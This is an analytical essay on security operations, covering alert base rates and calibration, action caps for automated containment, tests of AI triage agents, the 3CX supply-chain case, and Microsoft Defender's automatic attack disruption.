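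Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, combined base rates and costs in a decision tree and showed that it can be right to ignore an alarm, or to respond without one. For one detector, with a missed intrusion costing 500 times as much as a false alarm, ignoring every alarm was cheapest if fewer than about one session in 15 million was an intrusion. Treating every session as an intrusion was cheapest if more than about one in 140 was.

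They also applied the method to a simulated Air Force network, where 43 of 660,000 sessions in a day were intrusion attempts. The best setting caught 72 per cent of intrusions and flagged 15 in every 100,000 harmless sessions. At those rates, only about a quarter of the alarms would be real, but responding would still be correct because, at the 500-to-one cost ratio, a response is justified when the probability of an intrusion is above 0.2 per cent.

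### Confidence scores are not always probabilities

Security software rarely reports p, the probability that an alert is real. A detector may instead give a score from 0 to 1, and a language model may include a confidence figure with its verdict. Such a score is calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten alerts that score 0.9 are real.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) defines three useful measures of calibration. The expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus the share of answers that were correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. A lower Brier score is better, and saying 50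 per cent every time scores 0.25.

If software gives each of 100 alerts a 90 per cent probability of being real and only 40 are, its overconfidence gap is 50 percentage points. A rule that isolates the payroll server when the software's estimate exceeds 50 per cent would act on all 100 alerts, although their true probability of 40 per cent is below the threshold.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested language models on alerts from a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The confidence levels stated by two Gemini models had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18, so the first did no better than a constant estimate of 50 per cent. When the simulation isolated anything that a model labelled malicious with at least 0.8 confidence, it took 16 actions a day, 2 of them wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced this to 14 actions a day,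 1.3 of them wrong.

If those scores were probabilities, at most one action in twenty should have been wrong at the higher bar, but about one in eleven was. The run lasted only two simulated days, so these rates are based on two or three mistakes. Taken at face value, either error rate would still meet the payroll server's 50 per cent threshold. But an average over all targets does not show how often the model is wrong about payroll servers, and one wrongful action isolated an engineer who was handling an incident.

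Canale also found that the small models he fine-tuned for the task stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold would accept either all of their answers or none.

If a score ranks alerts in roughly the right order, an organisation can recalibrate it by using past alerts with known outcomes to fit a curve from scores to actual frequencies. Chowdhury and Tanvir did this for two simple classifiers on a public collection of network traffic, and report that their full method reduced cost-weighted losses by orders of magnitude. It is hard to say how much of this came from calibration, because the comparison condition escalated alerts only at a raw score of 0.7 or more, while the full method escalated them at a calibrated probability of 0.09. Lowering the threshold that far would prevent many costly misses by itself. The comparison also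 used simulated analysts.

Recalibration is also specific to the network that supplied the alerts. A calibration curve fitted on a network where attacks are common will overstate p on one where they are rare, which brings back the base-rate problem.

### Costs that nobody knows exactly

Lee, Fan and colleagues proposed weighing the damage from an attack against the cost of responding to it in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*. At the time, they knew of no intrusion detection system that did this. They measured both in points. The damage score is the severity of the attack multiplied by the importance of its target, which ranges from 1 for a Windows computer to 5 for a firewall. An attack that overwhelms a firewall scores 150, while the same attack on a Unix workstation scores 60.

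Their software responds only if the damage is at least as great as the cost of the response, so it just logs network scans. Their cost model also includes the damage done before the response takes effect, which corresponds to dL, and a penalty for disrupting legitimate activity. On recorded traffic from a simulated military network, their best version had a total cost of 24,646 points, compared with 27,105 for responding to every predicted intrusion and 38,256 for never responding.

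Those results assume that every correct response came in time to prevent all the damage. The software compares the two costs only after the detector has identified an attack, so it doesn't use p in the decision. Leaving p out did little harm in a test where the detectors' error rates were below 0.2 per cent, but it would be a serious omission where 91 per cent of alerts are false.

Later work refined the estimates. Stakhanova, Basu and Wong (2007) described a method that compares the cost of a response with the damage an intrusion would do if left alone, responds pre-emptively, and adjusts later choices according to whether earlier responses worked. Strasburg, Stakhanova and colleagues based the cost of a response on its daily upkeep, how well it suits the intrusion, and its effect on the system.

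A company cannot work out from any of this what an hour without its payroll server would cost. Ulvila and Gaffney observed that companies are reluctant to share such figures, and advised each organisation to estimate its own costs by working through the steps of its response. Lee and colleagues, citing earlier research on risk, warn that trying to put a number on every factor usually produces misleading results. They recommend judging relative sizes instead.

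Rough figures are enough for some decisions. If the laptop's L is a tenth of the invented $50,000, the threshold for acting without approval rises from 4 to 30 per cent. An alert that is 95 per cent likely to be real justifies isolation at both thresholds. For the payroll server, changing L by a factor of ten in either direction could put the threshold as low as 9 per cent or as high as 91, so an alert with a 60 per cent chance of being real may or may not justify acting without approval. That uncertainty is a reason to keep requiring approval for the server. If nobody can put an upper limit on C, as with erasing the only copy of a company's records, the formula gives no usable threshold and a prohibition makes more sense.

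### One bad rule on every machine

The calculation so far treats each alert separately, but the same mistake can affect thousands of machines at once. On 30 April 2026, Microsoft released an update to Defender, its antivirus software, that mistook legitimate certificates from the company DigiCert for malware. Windows uses these certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, administrators soon reported that Defender was removing the certificates.

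Other updates have caused similar errors. In November 2025, York University (2025) warned its staff about another faulty Defender update, which flagged harmless activity in two standard Windows programs. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* reports that in February 2026, one updated rule for web links caused Microsoft's hosted email service to quarantine genuine messages.

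Accounts are vulnerable in the same way. In April 2025, false alerts about leaked passwords locked users out at many organisations using Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that some affected accounts had passwords used nowhere else. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), one administrator found that a new Microsoft application had appeared in his organisation's system at 5 a.m. on a Saturday, apparently just before the accounts were blocked.

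An average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes will be spread out or happen all at once. Suppose each wrongful isolation costs $500, and software isolates 1,000 laptops over two years and is right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it wrongly isolates about 50 laptops, which costs $25,000 over the two years. Now suppose one new rule flags all 1,000 laptops for isolation within a minute, with a 5 per cent chance that the rule is faulty. The expected number of mistakes is still 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. A thousand wrongful isolations would cost $500,000 at the same rate, and probably much more, because the helpdesk can't release everyone at once and no one has a working colleague to cover for them.

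An action cap limits that loss by fixing how many times software may take an action in a given period without approval. With a cap of 20 isolations an hour, the faulty rule costs $10,000 before a person looks at it, and that person can then settle the other 980 cases with a single decision.

If the attack is real and d = 0.2, the delay caused by the cap costs another $10,000 for each of the 980 waiting laptops, or $9.8 million in all, compared with the $490,000 that the cap saves if the rule is faulty. On these figures, and ignoring the fee for one review, a low cap with a slow reviewer loses money on average unless the chance that the attack is real is below about 5 per cent.

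The balance shifts toward a cap if a mass outage costs more per laptop than an isolated mistake, and if reviewers answer one urgent question faster than a thousand routine ones. If C rises to $5,000 per laptop and quick review cuts d to 0.02, the cap lowers expected cost whenever the chance of a real attack is below 83 per cent. A cap therefore needs someone on call who can answer within minutes.

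*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a related problem, in which an agent's errors spread through its later unreviewed actions. The more actions run without review, the more harm each one is likely to do. In one example, the initial harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, so reviewing nothing would be best if errors didn't spread. Because they do, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. That share depends on how fast errors are assumed to spread. The model also treats all actions as interchangeable, so a SOC would still need the thresholds to choose which ones to review.

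A single cap should cover every rule and agent that can take a given action, because ten rules with their own caps of 20 can isolate 200 laptops between them. Servers and laptops need separate caps. If they shared one, an intruder could use it up by running old malware on 20 laptops, then attack a server that the software can no longer isolate without approval.

A limit on alerts is a poor substitute for a limit on actions. Elastic's ready-made detection rule *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected* runs every 15 minutes and produces at most 100 alerts each time. A playbook that disabled one account per alert could still disable 400 accounts in an hour.

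## Closing alerts automatically

If the software closes an alert at 3 a.m. because it wrongly attributes a new administrator account on the domain controller to a contractor, nobody notices and the intruder keeps the account. If it instead isolates the payroll server by mistake, someone in finance will phone the helpdesk by nine, and the SOC will learn of the mistake and which rule caused it.

Unlike wrongful containment, wrongful closures pile up without producing complaints. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may get no further review. Anyone can reopen it with a click, but nobody has a reason to. A SOC that judged its software by complaints alone would therefore miss these errors.

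### How many alerts nobody reads

The best-known figure for false alarms, 99 per cent, appears in the title of *99% False Positives*, a study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) of how SOC analysts see the alarms their tools produce. The study was qualitative, so its title is a poor basis for an industry-wide rate, though later papers use it as one. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the study for rates "approaching 99%", next to industry reports that put the rate at 40 to 45 per cent.

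Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a false positive. Tsegai and colleagues describe "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate on that network, such as an administrator deleting old backups at night. Not everyone counts these as false positives.

Alert volumes vary even more. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) found no standard benchmark, and the reports it reviewed ranged from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand. In a survey by the vendor Prophet Security, *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), the median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, but the largest organisations raised the average to nearly 1,000. Another vendor, Vectra AI, surveyed 1,450 people and found an average of 2,992, down from 3,832 a year earlier, according to TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026).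 Companies' own use of AI is adding more alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685 per cent between February and June 2026, and that 94.1 per cent of them were noise.

Prophet Security puts the median time for a thorough investigation near 45 minutes. At that rate, even the median organisation would need 75 hours a day to investigate 100 alerts, which is more than nine eight-hour shifts. Eighteen per cent of the SOCs Prophet Security surveyed have fewer than five full-time analysts.

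Most teams therefore leave some alerts uninvestigated. In a November 2026 survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI investigation software, 55 per cent of alerts were never investigated or validated, and only 2 per cent of organisations fully investigated every alert (Kelly, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, 2026). Other vendors' surveys give different numbers. In Crogl's poll of 649 practitioners, enterprises investigated 37 per cent of daily alerts (*New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts*, 2026). Vectra's respondents left 63 per cent unaddressed, and Prophet Security's 250 respondents left 28 per cent uninvestigated (Expert Insights, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*, 2026).

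Each of these companies sells products to deal with unread alerts, and surveys record what staff believe rather than what the logs contain. I don't trust any one of the percentages, but I would be surprised if the true figure were close to zero.

### How a useless tool can be 99.9 per cent accurate

If 10 of 10,000 alerts are real, software that closes all 10,000 is 99.9 per cent accurate but misses every attack. A tool that sends 500 alerts to analysts, including nine of the ten real ones, and closes the rest is about 95 per cent accurate but misses only one attack.

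| Measure | Closes everything | Sends 500 alerts to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| Closed alerts that were harmless | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Attacks missed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless alerts sent to analysts | 0 | 491 |

Because attacks are rare, a tool that closes every alert can score higher on accuracy than a useful one. The share of closures that were correct hardly separates the two either, since almost any closure is correct. A buyer needs to know both the miss rate, meaning the share of real attacks that the tool closes, and the number of alerts it leaves for people. Neither is enough alone, because a tool can leave no alerts by closing everything or miss no attacks by escalating everything.

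It also matters whether the miss rate counts alerts or attacks. One intrusion may raise six alerts, and closing five of them does little harm if an analyst reads the sixth. In one of Canale's experiments, a model closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had also raised another alert that went to an analyst.

### Tests of AI triage

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 provide enough data to apply these measures. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and had AI agents investigate one alert at a time. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (*Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, 2026) gave language models alerts from two public collections of network traffic. Canale planted attacks in a simulated company. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, 2025) measured a system in use in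 Sophos' own SOC. Bono (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, 2025) tested a Microsoft product with 167 professional analysts, some of whom worked without it.

| Test | Sample | Source of the right answers | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, best of five common agent designs | 1,247 alerts, 225 from attacks | The dataset's record of the attack | 40.4% | 1 of 1,022 |
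| Tsegai and colleagues, their own design | The same | The same | 3.1% | 12 of 1,022 |
| Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-5 | 135 alerts, 55 from attacks | Dataset labels | 3 of 55 | 0 of 80 |
| Canale, Gemini 4 alone | 39 detected attacks | The simulator | 12 of 39 | 3.3 a day, down from 32.7 |
| Canale, Gemini 4 behind a fixed policy | 127 detected attacks | The simulator | None lost by the model | 5.8 a day, down from 17.8 |
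| Turcotte and colleagues | 3.1 million alerts over six months | Analysts' own decisions | 1.36% | 39% of alerts still went to analysts |
| Bono, analysts without AI | 93 reported emails, 11 malicious | Expert graders | 21% | 58% of the emails they flagged |

The gap between 40 per cent and GPT-5's 3 of 55 probably has two causes. Tsegai and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an older model. Their agents also had to find the evidence, whereas Jajodia and colleagues supplied the relevant network recording with each alert.

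The main difficulty was finding the evidence. One of the five designs, ReAct, uses the result of each search to choose the next. It dismissed 30 per cent of attack alerts when at least one search returned records and 99 per cent when none did. An empty search can mean that nothing happened or that the agent looked in the wrong place, but the agents tended to treat it as a sign that nothing had happened. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. In one design, the review stage corrected 16 wrong verdicts and changed 79 right ones to wrong.

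In response, Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA, which splits the work among three models. The first investigates and gives a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and the third decides. The third may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was complete enough. That rule seems right to me regardless of the rest of the design, because closing an alert is the one verdict that nobody checks.

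The 3.1 per cent figure warrants more caution because the test was largely about recognising web scans. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule fired on anything harmless in the sample. A one-line instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have known that beforehand, and on most real networks web errors are usually harmless. AIDA missed four of the five alerts from other stages of the attack, including one of the two in which the intruder gained higher privileges. On a second recorded attack it did well, missing one alert in 20.

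The three-model arrangement also may not explain the low miss rate. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating model working alone caught the same number of attacks as the full design. The other two models reduced the number of false alarms from about five to one.

Newer models still miss attacks when they can close alerts without limits. In Canale's November 2026 simulation, Gemini 4 removed 90 per cent of the false alarms but closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier software had detected. Canale then added a fixed policy to limit what the model could close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more and rare, severe signals went straight to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. The model also received better-filtered alerts. Over three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless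 of the model's decision, and the model missed none of the other 25. In three new periods, it missed 4 of 23.

The policy kept the model from wrongly closing alerts for most of the attacks by not asking it about them. That is a good way to use a fallible tool, but it depends on the risk score, and an attack that scores 0.3 gets no such protection.

A specialised model can rank alerts worse than random selection would. *CT0* (2026) ranked 47,064 groups of alerts, taken from 1.59 million, and measured what share of the groups containing attacks fell in the quarter that analysts would have time to read. Ranking the groups by their number of alerts put 42.4 per cent of the attack groups in that quarter. The paper's security model put 6.0 per cent there, while random selection would have put about 25 per cent there.

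### When the answer key is a person

The Sophos figures are the only ones here from production, and the sample is very large. But the system learns from what analysts did with similar alerts, and Turcotte and colleagues also score it against analysts' decisions. If analysts habitually dismiss some kind of real attack, the system will learn to dismiss it, and each dismissal will count as a success.

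Even if the 1.36 per cent figure is accurate, it is not negligible at this scale. Analysts investigated about 13 per cent of the alerts in the data used to develop the system. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts deserved investigation, the software closed some 5,700 that analysts would have pursued, or about 30 a day across all of Sophos' customers. Many of those probably belonged to attacks that other alerts revealed, since a typical investigation covered about five alerts.

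Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, asked 12 employees of a real SOC to triage alarms from their own network. The employees reached the right verdict in 83 per cent of cases but could rarely justify it correctly. Analysts' labels are therefore useful evidence, but a poor substitute for ground truth.

Labels also stop being independent once analysts can see the machine's verdict. In Bono's trial, the Microsoft agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so he inserted some false verdicts. Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict on a phishing email missed the phishing 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for analysts who saw no verdict on the same emails.

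Microsoft's product closes the emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono argues that his result supports this, because people mostly agree with the agent anyway. I am not convinced, because analysts can catch malicious emails that the agent misses. Suppose the agent catches 80 per cent of malicious emails, roughly what Microsoft measures on large samples, and analysts confirm 88 per cent of those, as they did in the trial. If nobody reads the emails the agent considers harmless, the combined system catches 0.8 × 0.88, or 70 per cent. If analysts read them with the agent's verdict in view, they recover 54 per cent of the malicious emails it missed, and the total rises to 81 per cent. If they read them without seeing the verdict, the total rises to about 87 per cent.

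That extra reading takes time because nearly nine in ten reported emails were harmless, and a company might reasonably decide it has better uses for its analysts. Analysts in the trial found between 3 and 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but this does not show that a second look is useless.

### 3CX

In March 2023, attackers put malicious code into the desktop app of 3CX, a maker of business phone software with more than 600,000 customers. In a supply-chain attack like this one, victims install the malware themselves because it comes inside a product they trust. The app had a valid digital signature, according to Splunk's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*.

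By 22 March, detections of 3CX's app by SentinelOne's security software had surged, and customers were asking on 3CX's forum whether the alerts were false positives, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*. 3CX's support team knew of the alerts but took no action for a week, according to *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious* (Dissent, 2023). On 29 March another security company, CrowdStrike, reported malicious activity from the app.

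3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said his team had checked the app on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. The scan found no threats, so "we considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive", he said (Vumetric, *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive*, 2023). The team checked again a few days later and got the same result. Galea added that such alerts were not unusual for internet phone apps.

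A reasonable person, or an AI agent, might close that alert because a trusted supplier had signed the program, a reputation check had found nothing, and similar alerts had been wrong before. A sudden wave of alerts about a widely used program also looks just like the result of a faulty antivirus update, which is what caused the DigiCert alerts of 2026.

But the clean scan was weak evidence. SentinelOne had reacted to what the program did, and a scan that recognises known malicious files is little help in detecting a new one. Relying on the clean scan was the same mistake the AI agents made with empty searches. It would have been better to explain the behaviour, such as why a phone app was downloading icon files with data hidden in them from a public code site.

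In this case, people overruled detection software that was right. SentinelOne's product had been blocking the app automatically for much of that week, according to IT Supply Chain's *SmoothOperator*. SentinelOne later traced the first infection attempt to 8 March. A triage system trained on that week's human verdicts would have learned to close the alerts. CRN's *3CX Attack Shows The Dangers Of ‘Alert Fatigue’ For Cybersecurity* quotes a security executive who blames the delay partly on years of false alarms.

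### Re-examining closed alerts

A SOC can estimate how many real attacks its software closes by having analysts re-examine a random sample of the closed alerts. If the software closed N alerts, and a sample of n contains k real attacks, it probably closed about N × k/n attacks. The miss rate is this estimate divided by the sum of the estimate and the number of attacks the software caught.

Suppose analysts re-examine 100 closures a day from the tool that catches nine attacks and closes 9,500 alerts daily. Over a year, they check 36,500 of about 3.5 million closures, or one in 95. If they find four attacks, the tool closed an estimated 380 in total. It caught 3,285 that year, so its miss rate is about 10 per cent. An estimate based on only four finds is rough, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 23 per cent.

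A short audit can find no errors even when the software is missing most attacks. If analysts re-examine 300 closures from one day and find no attacks, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of closures were attacks (the usual rule is 3 divided by the sample size). But 1 per cent of 9,500 closures is 95 missed attacks, compared with nine caught, so the software could pass the audit while missing about nine attacks in ten.

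Sampling some closures more heavily than others helps analysts estimate the miss rate. They might re-examine one in ten closures that involve servers or administrators and one in 200 of the rest, then count each attack they find in the first group as 10 and each in the second as 200. The reviewers should not see the original verdict, given what happened in Bono's trial. They will still miss some attacks, so the true miss rate will be somewhat higher than the estimate.

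Random audits would not have protected 3CX's customers, because a reviewer on 23 March would probably have repeated the same VirusTotal check. Searching closed alerts on 29 March would have helped. A SOC that keeps the evidence behind each closure can reopen every alert involving a program, address or account as soon as someone learns it is malicious.

Neither method works if the software has stopped raising the alert. After closing the same false alarm twenty times, an analyst may write an exception telling the tool to ignore it. Elastic warned 3CX users not to write exceptions for certain alerts about the app. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception suppresses every future alert that matches it, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as closing a single alert, and probably an expiry date.

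### Is a bad investigator better than none?

Dropzone might fairly object that this holds software to a standard that SOCs do not meet. If people never look at 55 per cent of alerts, the alternative to imperfect software is often no investigation. Sixty per cent of Prophet Security's respondents said an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 alerts are real and analysts read 45 per cent of the queue. If they chose alerts at random and never made a mistake, they would catch four or five attacks. Software that missed 31 per cent of the attacks, as Gemini 4 did working alone in Canale's simulation, would catch about seven.

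Analysts don't choose alerts at random, though. They start with the ones that look most serious, and if those include eight of the ten attacks, replacing the analysts with the software would mean catching one fewer attack. It would be better for analysts to keep reading the alerts they read now, and for the software to read the remaining 5,500 and escalate any that look suspicious. The software would catch one of the other two attacks, perhaps both.

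At AIDA's false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent, the software would send analysts about 65 more harmless alerts a day. Reviewing them at 45 minutes each would take six extra shifts. A team that cannot staff those shifts would have to raise the threshold for escalation and accept more misses, or stop reading some of the alerts it reads now.

Closing alerts automatically can also hide gaps in investigation. A manager who sees 5,500 unread alerts knows about the gap and can ask for more staff. Once software has marked them all "investigated, harmless", the gap disappears from the figures, even if some of the alerts point to real attacks. The software should record which alerts no person has seen and why it classified each one as harmless, so that auditors can sample them and later searches can find them.

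Based on these numbers, I would let software close an alert on its own when it has positive evidence of a harmless cause, the target is unimportant and someone audits the results. The alert about the new administrator account at 3 a.m. doesn't qualify, because the target is important. A plausible story about a contractor is not enough to close it, and the analyst on duty should at least check that the contractor exists.

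## Containing attacks automatically

If the analyst on duty at 3 a.m. finds that no contractor is responsible for the new administrator account, someone has to stop the intruder, possibly within minutes. Several companies sell software that will do this without human approval, but most of the evidence about how well it works comes from those companies.

### How Microsoft Defender contains an attack

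Microsoft's Defender products monitor an organisation's computers, accounts, email and cloud applications. According to Microsoft, a feature called automatic attack disruption combines signals from all these sources into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and then contains them. It acts only when the evidence for the whole incident is strong, whereas antivirus software may block a file because of one suspicious sign.

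At 3 a.m., an analyst would see three separate alerts, for the scrambled documents on the laptop, the deleted backups on the payroll server and the new administrator account. Each could have an innocent explanation. If the new account had logged in to all three machines, using software to combine the alerts would give much better evidence of ransomware and show which account to stop.

Defender has four main ways to contain an attack:

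| Action | What Defender does | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Blocks communication between a suspicious machine and others | Everything that doesn't need that machine |
| Isolate a device (in preview) | Cuts most of a machine's own connections for a limited time | Work that needs no network |
| Disable a user | Suspends the account in the organisation's login system | Nothing that needs the account |
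| Contain a user | Has protected machines block the account's logins, file access and connections | Some normal activity, since the account stays enabled |

If the attacker is working from a machine that doesn't run Defender, the machines that do can block its address.

Containing a user allows a response to an attack on a domain controller without cutting the machine off. Fenigshtein (2025) explains in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* that Defender uses separate detectors for such machines and tries to identify the user behind an attack. If malware runs under the server's own system account, Defender looks for whoever created the service that launched the malware. In the 3 a.m. case, Defender could block the new administrator account while everyone else kept signing in.

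Defender also acts on weaker signals when the target is a critical machine such as a domain controller, because an alert is more likely to be real on a machine with little routine activity. This is a sound use of base rates, but the routine activity that does occur, such as a contractor creating an administrator account at night, can look a lot like an attack.

### One case, timed

Device isolation is the newest of the four actions. Microsoft limits it to workstations, which fits the earlier conclusion that isolating a laptop can be automatic but isolating a server should not be. Microsoft also published a timeline of one case at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC.

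Sometime between 8:30 and 9:22, a QNET employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker. At 9:23:20, two detection engines raised alerts. Defender took 102 seconds to correlate them and decide to isolate the machine, another 14 to start the playbook and 12 to finish it. The machine was off the network 128 seconds after the first alert, before anyone in QNET's SOC had acted.

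The containment was impressively fast, but its time is measured from detection, when the file could already have been open for as long as 53 minutes. Faster containment would not shorten that earlier delay. Microsoft calls the two engines independent, but both were reacting to the same behaviour on the same machine, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. The case also does not establish what isolation prevented, because the attacker had not yet tried to reach another machine and nobody knows how soon that would have happened.

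### Exclusions, notification and undo

Customers can exempt user accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from attack disruption. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against doing so because an exempt machine loses the protection. A customer who wants no automatic containment at all has to open a support case and explain why.

Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* suggests exempting sensitive accounts from automated responses. Exempting an on-call engineer's account would stop the software from locking the engineer out during an outage, but it would also make the account more useful to an attacker who stole it. The exclusions do not apply to responses triggered by the customer's own detection rules, so those responses can still affect an exempt account.

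Microsoft states that attack disruption can act without approval on devices whose automation level is "Semi". Administrators set this level for each group of devices, and the strictest "Semi" level requires approval for all repairs, such as removing a file. A manager who chose it for the payroll server could reasonably but wrongly expect Defender to require approval before containing the server. Automatic containment is either on or off, with no option to approve each action. The closest alternative is to exclude the server and rely on an analyst to contain it by hand.

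After Defender acts, the incident page shows a yellow banner, a tag and a label on each contained account or machine. Emails to staff who subscribe to incident notifications also include the tag. These notices may not alert a manager overnight. An analyst can undo an action by selecting the account or machine and releasing it, but Microsoft warns that releasing it too early could let the attacker resume.

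Other software can accidentally re-enable an account that attack disruption has disabled. Some companies regularly run a script to make sure every current employee's account is enabled. Microsoft cautions that such a script could reactivate a disabled account while the attack is still going on.

### An agent that suspends accounts

In July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber released an AI agent that contains takeovers of Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. Its customers are managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, the agent suspends the account, forces a password reset, disrupts active sessions and records its reasoning. If its confidence is below a set threshold, it passes the case to a human analyst. The company says containment takes less than two minutes on average and took 21 seconds in the fastest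 case.

Ending open sessions is an important part of containment. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide to defending against automated attacks, notes that blocking new sign-ins may leave an intruder's existing session open. It advises organisations to ask their security provider whether disabling an account also ends its open sessions in every application, and to ask for proof.

Blackpoint calls the product an agent, but it seems to have little freedom once it decides to act. The announcement describes one fixed set of steps, all aimed at a single account, so a customer can know beforehand the worst it will do to an employee. Defender can take more actions on more kinds of target, so it has more ways to stop an attack but can also make more mistakes.

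Blackpoint gives no error rate. It ran the model alongside analysts until the model's recommendations "consistently matched validated SOC judgment", and it still retrains the model on analysts' decisions. As with the Sophos system that closes alerts, a mistake the model shares with the analysts would count as a success. Blackpoint's descriptions of the training data also conflict. The blog post mentions millions of accounts and thousands of breaches, while a press release from the same day, Blackpoint Cyber (2026), mentions nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches.

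### How fast attackers move

The argument for products like these is that an attacker may finish before a person can respond. Companies that investigate break-ins publish yearly figures on attackers' speed. The best known is breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Palo Alto Networks (2026) measured the time to data theft in more than 750 major cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) measured how soon intruders pass their access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware.

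| What the figure measures | 2025 | Earlier | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to another system, average for criminal attacks | 29 minutes | About 48 minutes (2024) | CrowdStrike |
| Time to data theft, fastest quarter of cases | 72 minutes | 285 minutes (a year earlier) | Palo Alto Networks |
| First access to hand-off, median | 22 seconds | More than 8 hours (2022) | Mandiant |
| Intruder's time in the network before discovery, median | 14 days | 11 days (a year earlier) | Mandiant |

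All three companies sell detection or response services, so they benefit if customers think attackers are fast. Each also counts only its own cases, a limitation that SANS, a security training organisation, notes in its comparison of the 2026 reports. The FBI's guide repeats the 29-minute and 72-minute figures from the companies, so it does not independently confirm them.

The 22-second figure is the most dramatic but the least useful. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-offs occurred in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The delay has nearly disappeared because the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself. Defenders can therefore no longer leave an apparently minor infection until the afternoon, though this doesn't mean they have only 22 seconds to save the network.

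The increase in the median time before discovery weakens the case for automatic containment. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as IT workers under false pretences. Saving ten minutes gains little against an intruder who has been in the network for two weeks, and isolating the first compromised machine found could warn them before the defenders know about the others.

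Defenders have much less time to contain ransomware. In an older analysis of dozens of cases, Microsoft estimated that analysts had less than 20 minutes to limit an attack once the intruder began deploying the ransomware. In 2022, researchers at Splunk timed how long ten ransomware families took to encrypt nearly 100,000 files. The median was about 43 minutes, and the fastest family, LockBit, took less than six minutes.

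### How fast people respond

Prophet Security's median time for a thorough investigation is 45 minutes, which is longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time, but an analyst can isolate a laptop before finishing the investigation. In an unsigned and rather admiring company profile, YesPress reports that Blackpoint's human-led service responds in an average of 7 minutes for cloud accounts and 16 for customers' own networks. If those figures are right, the new agent saves about five minutes per cloud account.

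According to the profile, the earlier speed came from removing a different delay, the wait for the customer's permission. Other providers would alert the customer and wait, whereas Blackpoint's analysts acted first and informed the customer afterwards. Much of the benefit of automation may therefore come from deciding in advance who can act. An organisation can do this without letting software decide whether to act, but it needs someone with that authority on duty at all hours.

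These response times can't be compared directly with breakout times, because response times are counted from detection and breakout times from when the intruder gets in. Suppose an intruder moves to a second machine after 29 minutes. Analysts who need 16 minutes will stop them only if detection comes in the first 13, while software that needs two minutes will stop them if it comes in the first 27. If detection takes longer than that, both are too late, and better detection would help more than faster containment. If the only person who can approve isolation takes half an hour to answer the phone, approval will come too late even if detection is immediate.

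The number of attacks matters as much as their speed. The FBI describes a case in which attackers who had compromised a supplier tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' environments. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need more than 37 hours.

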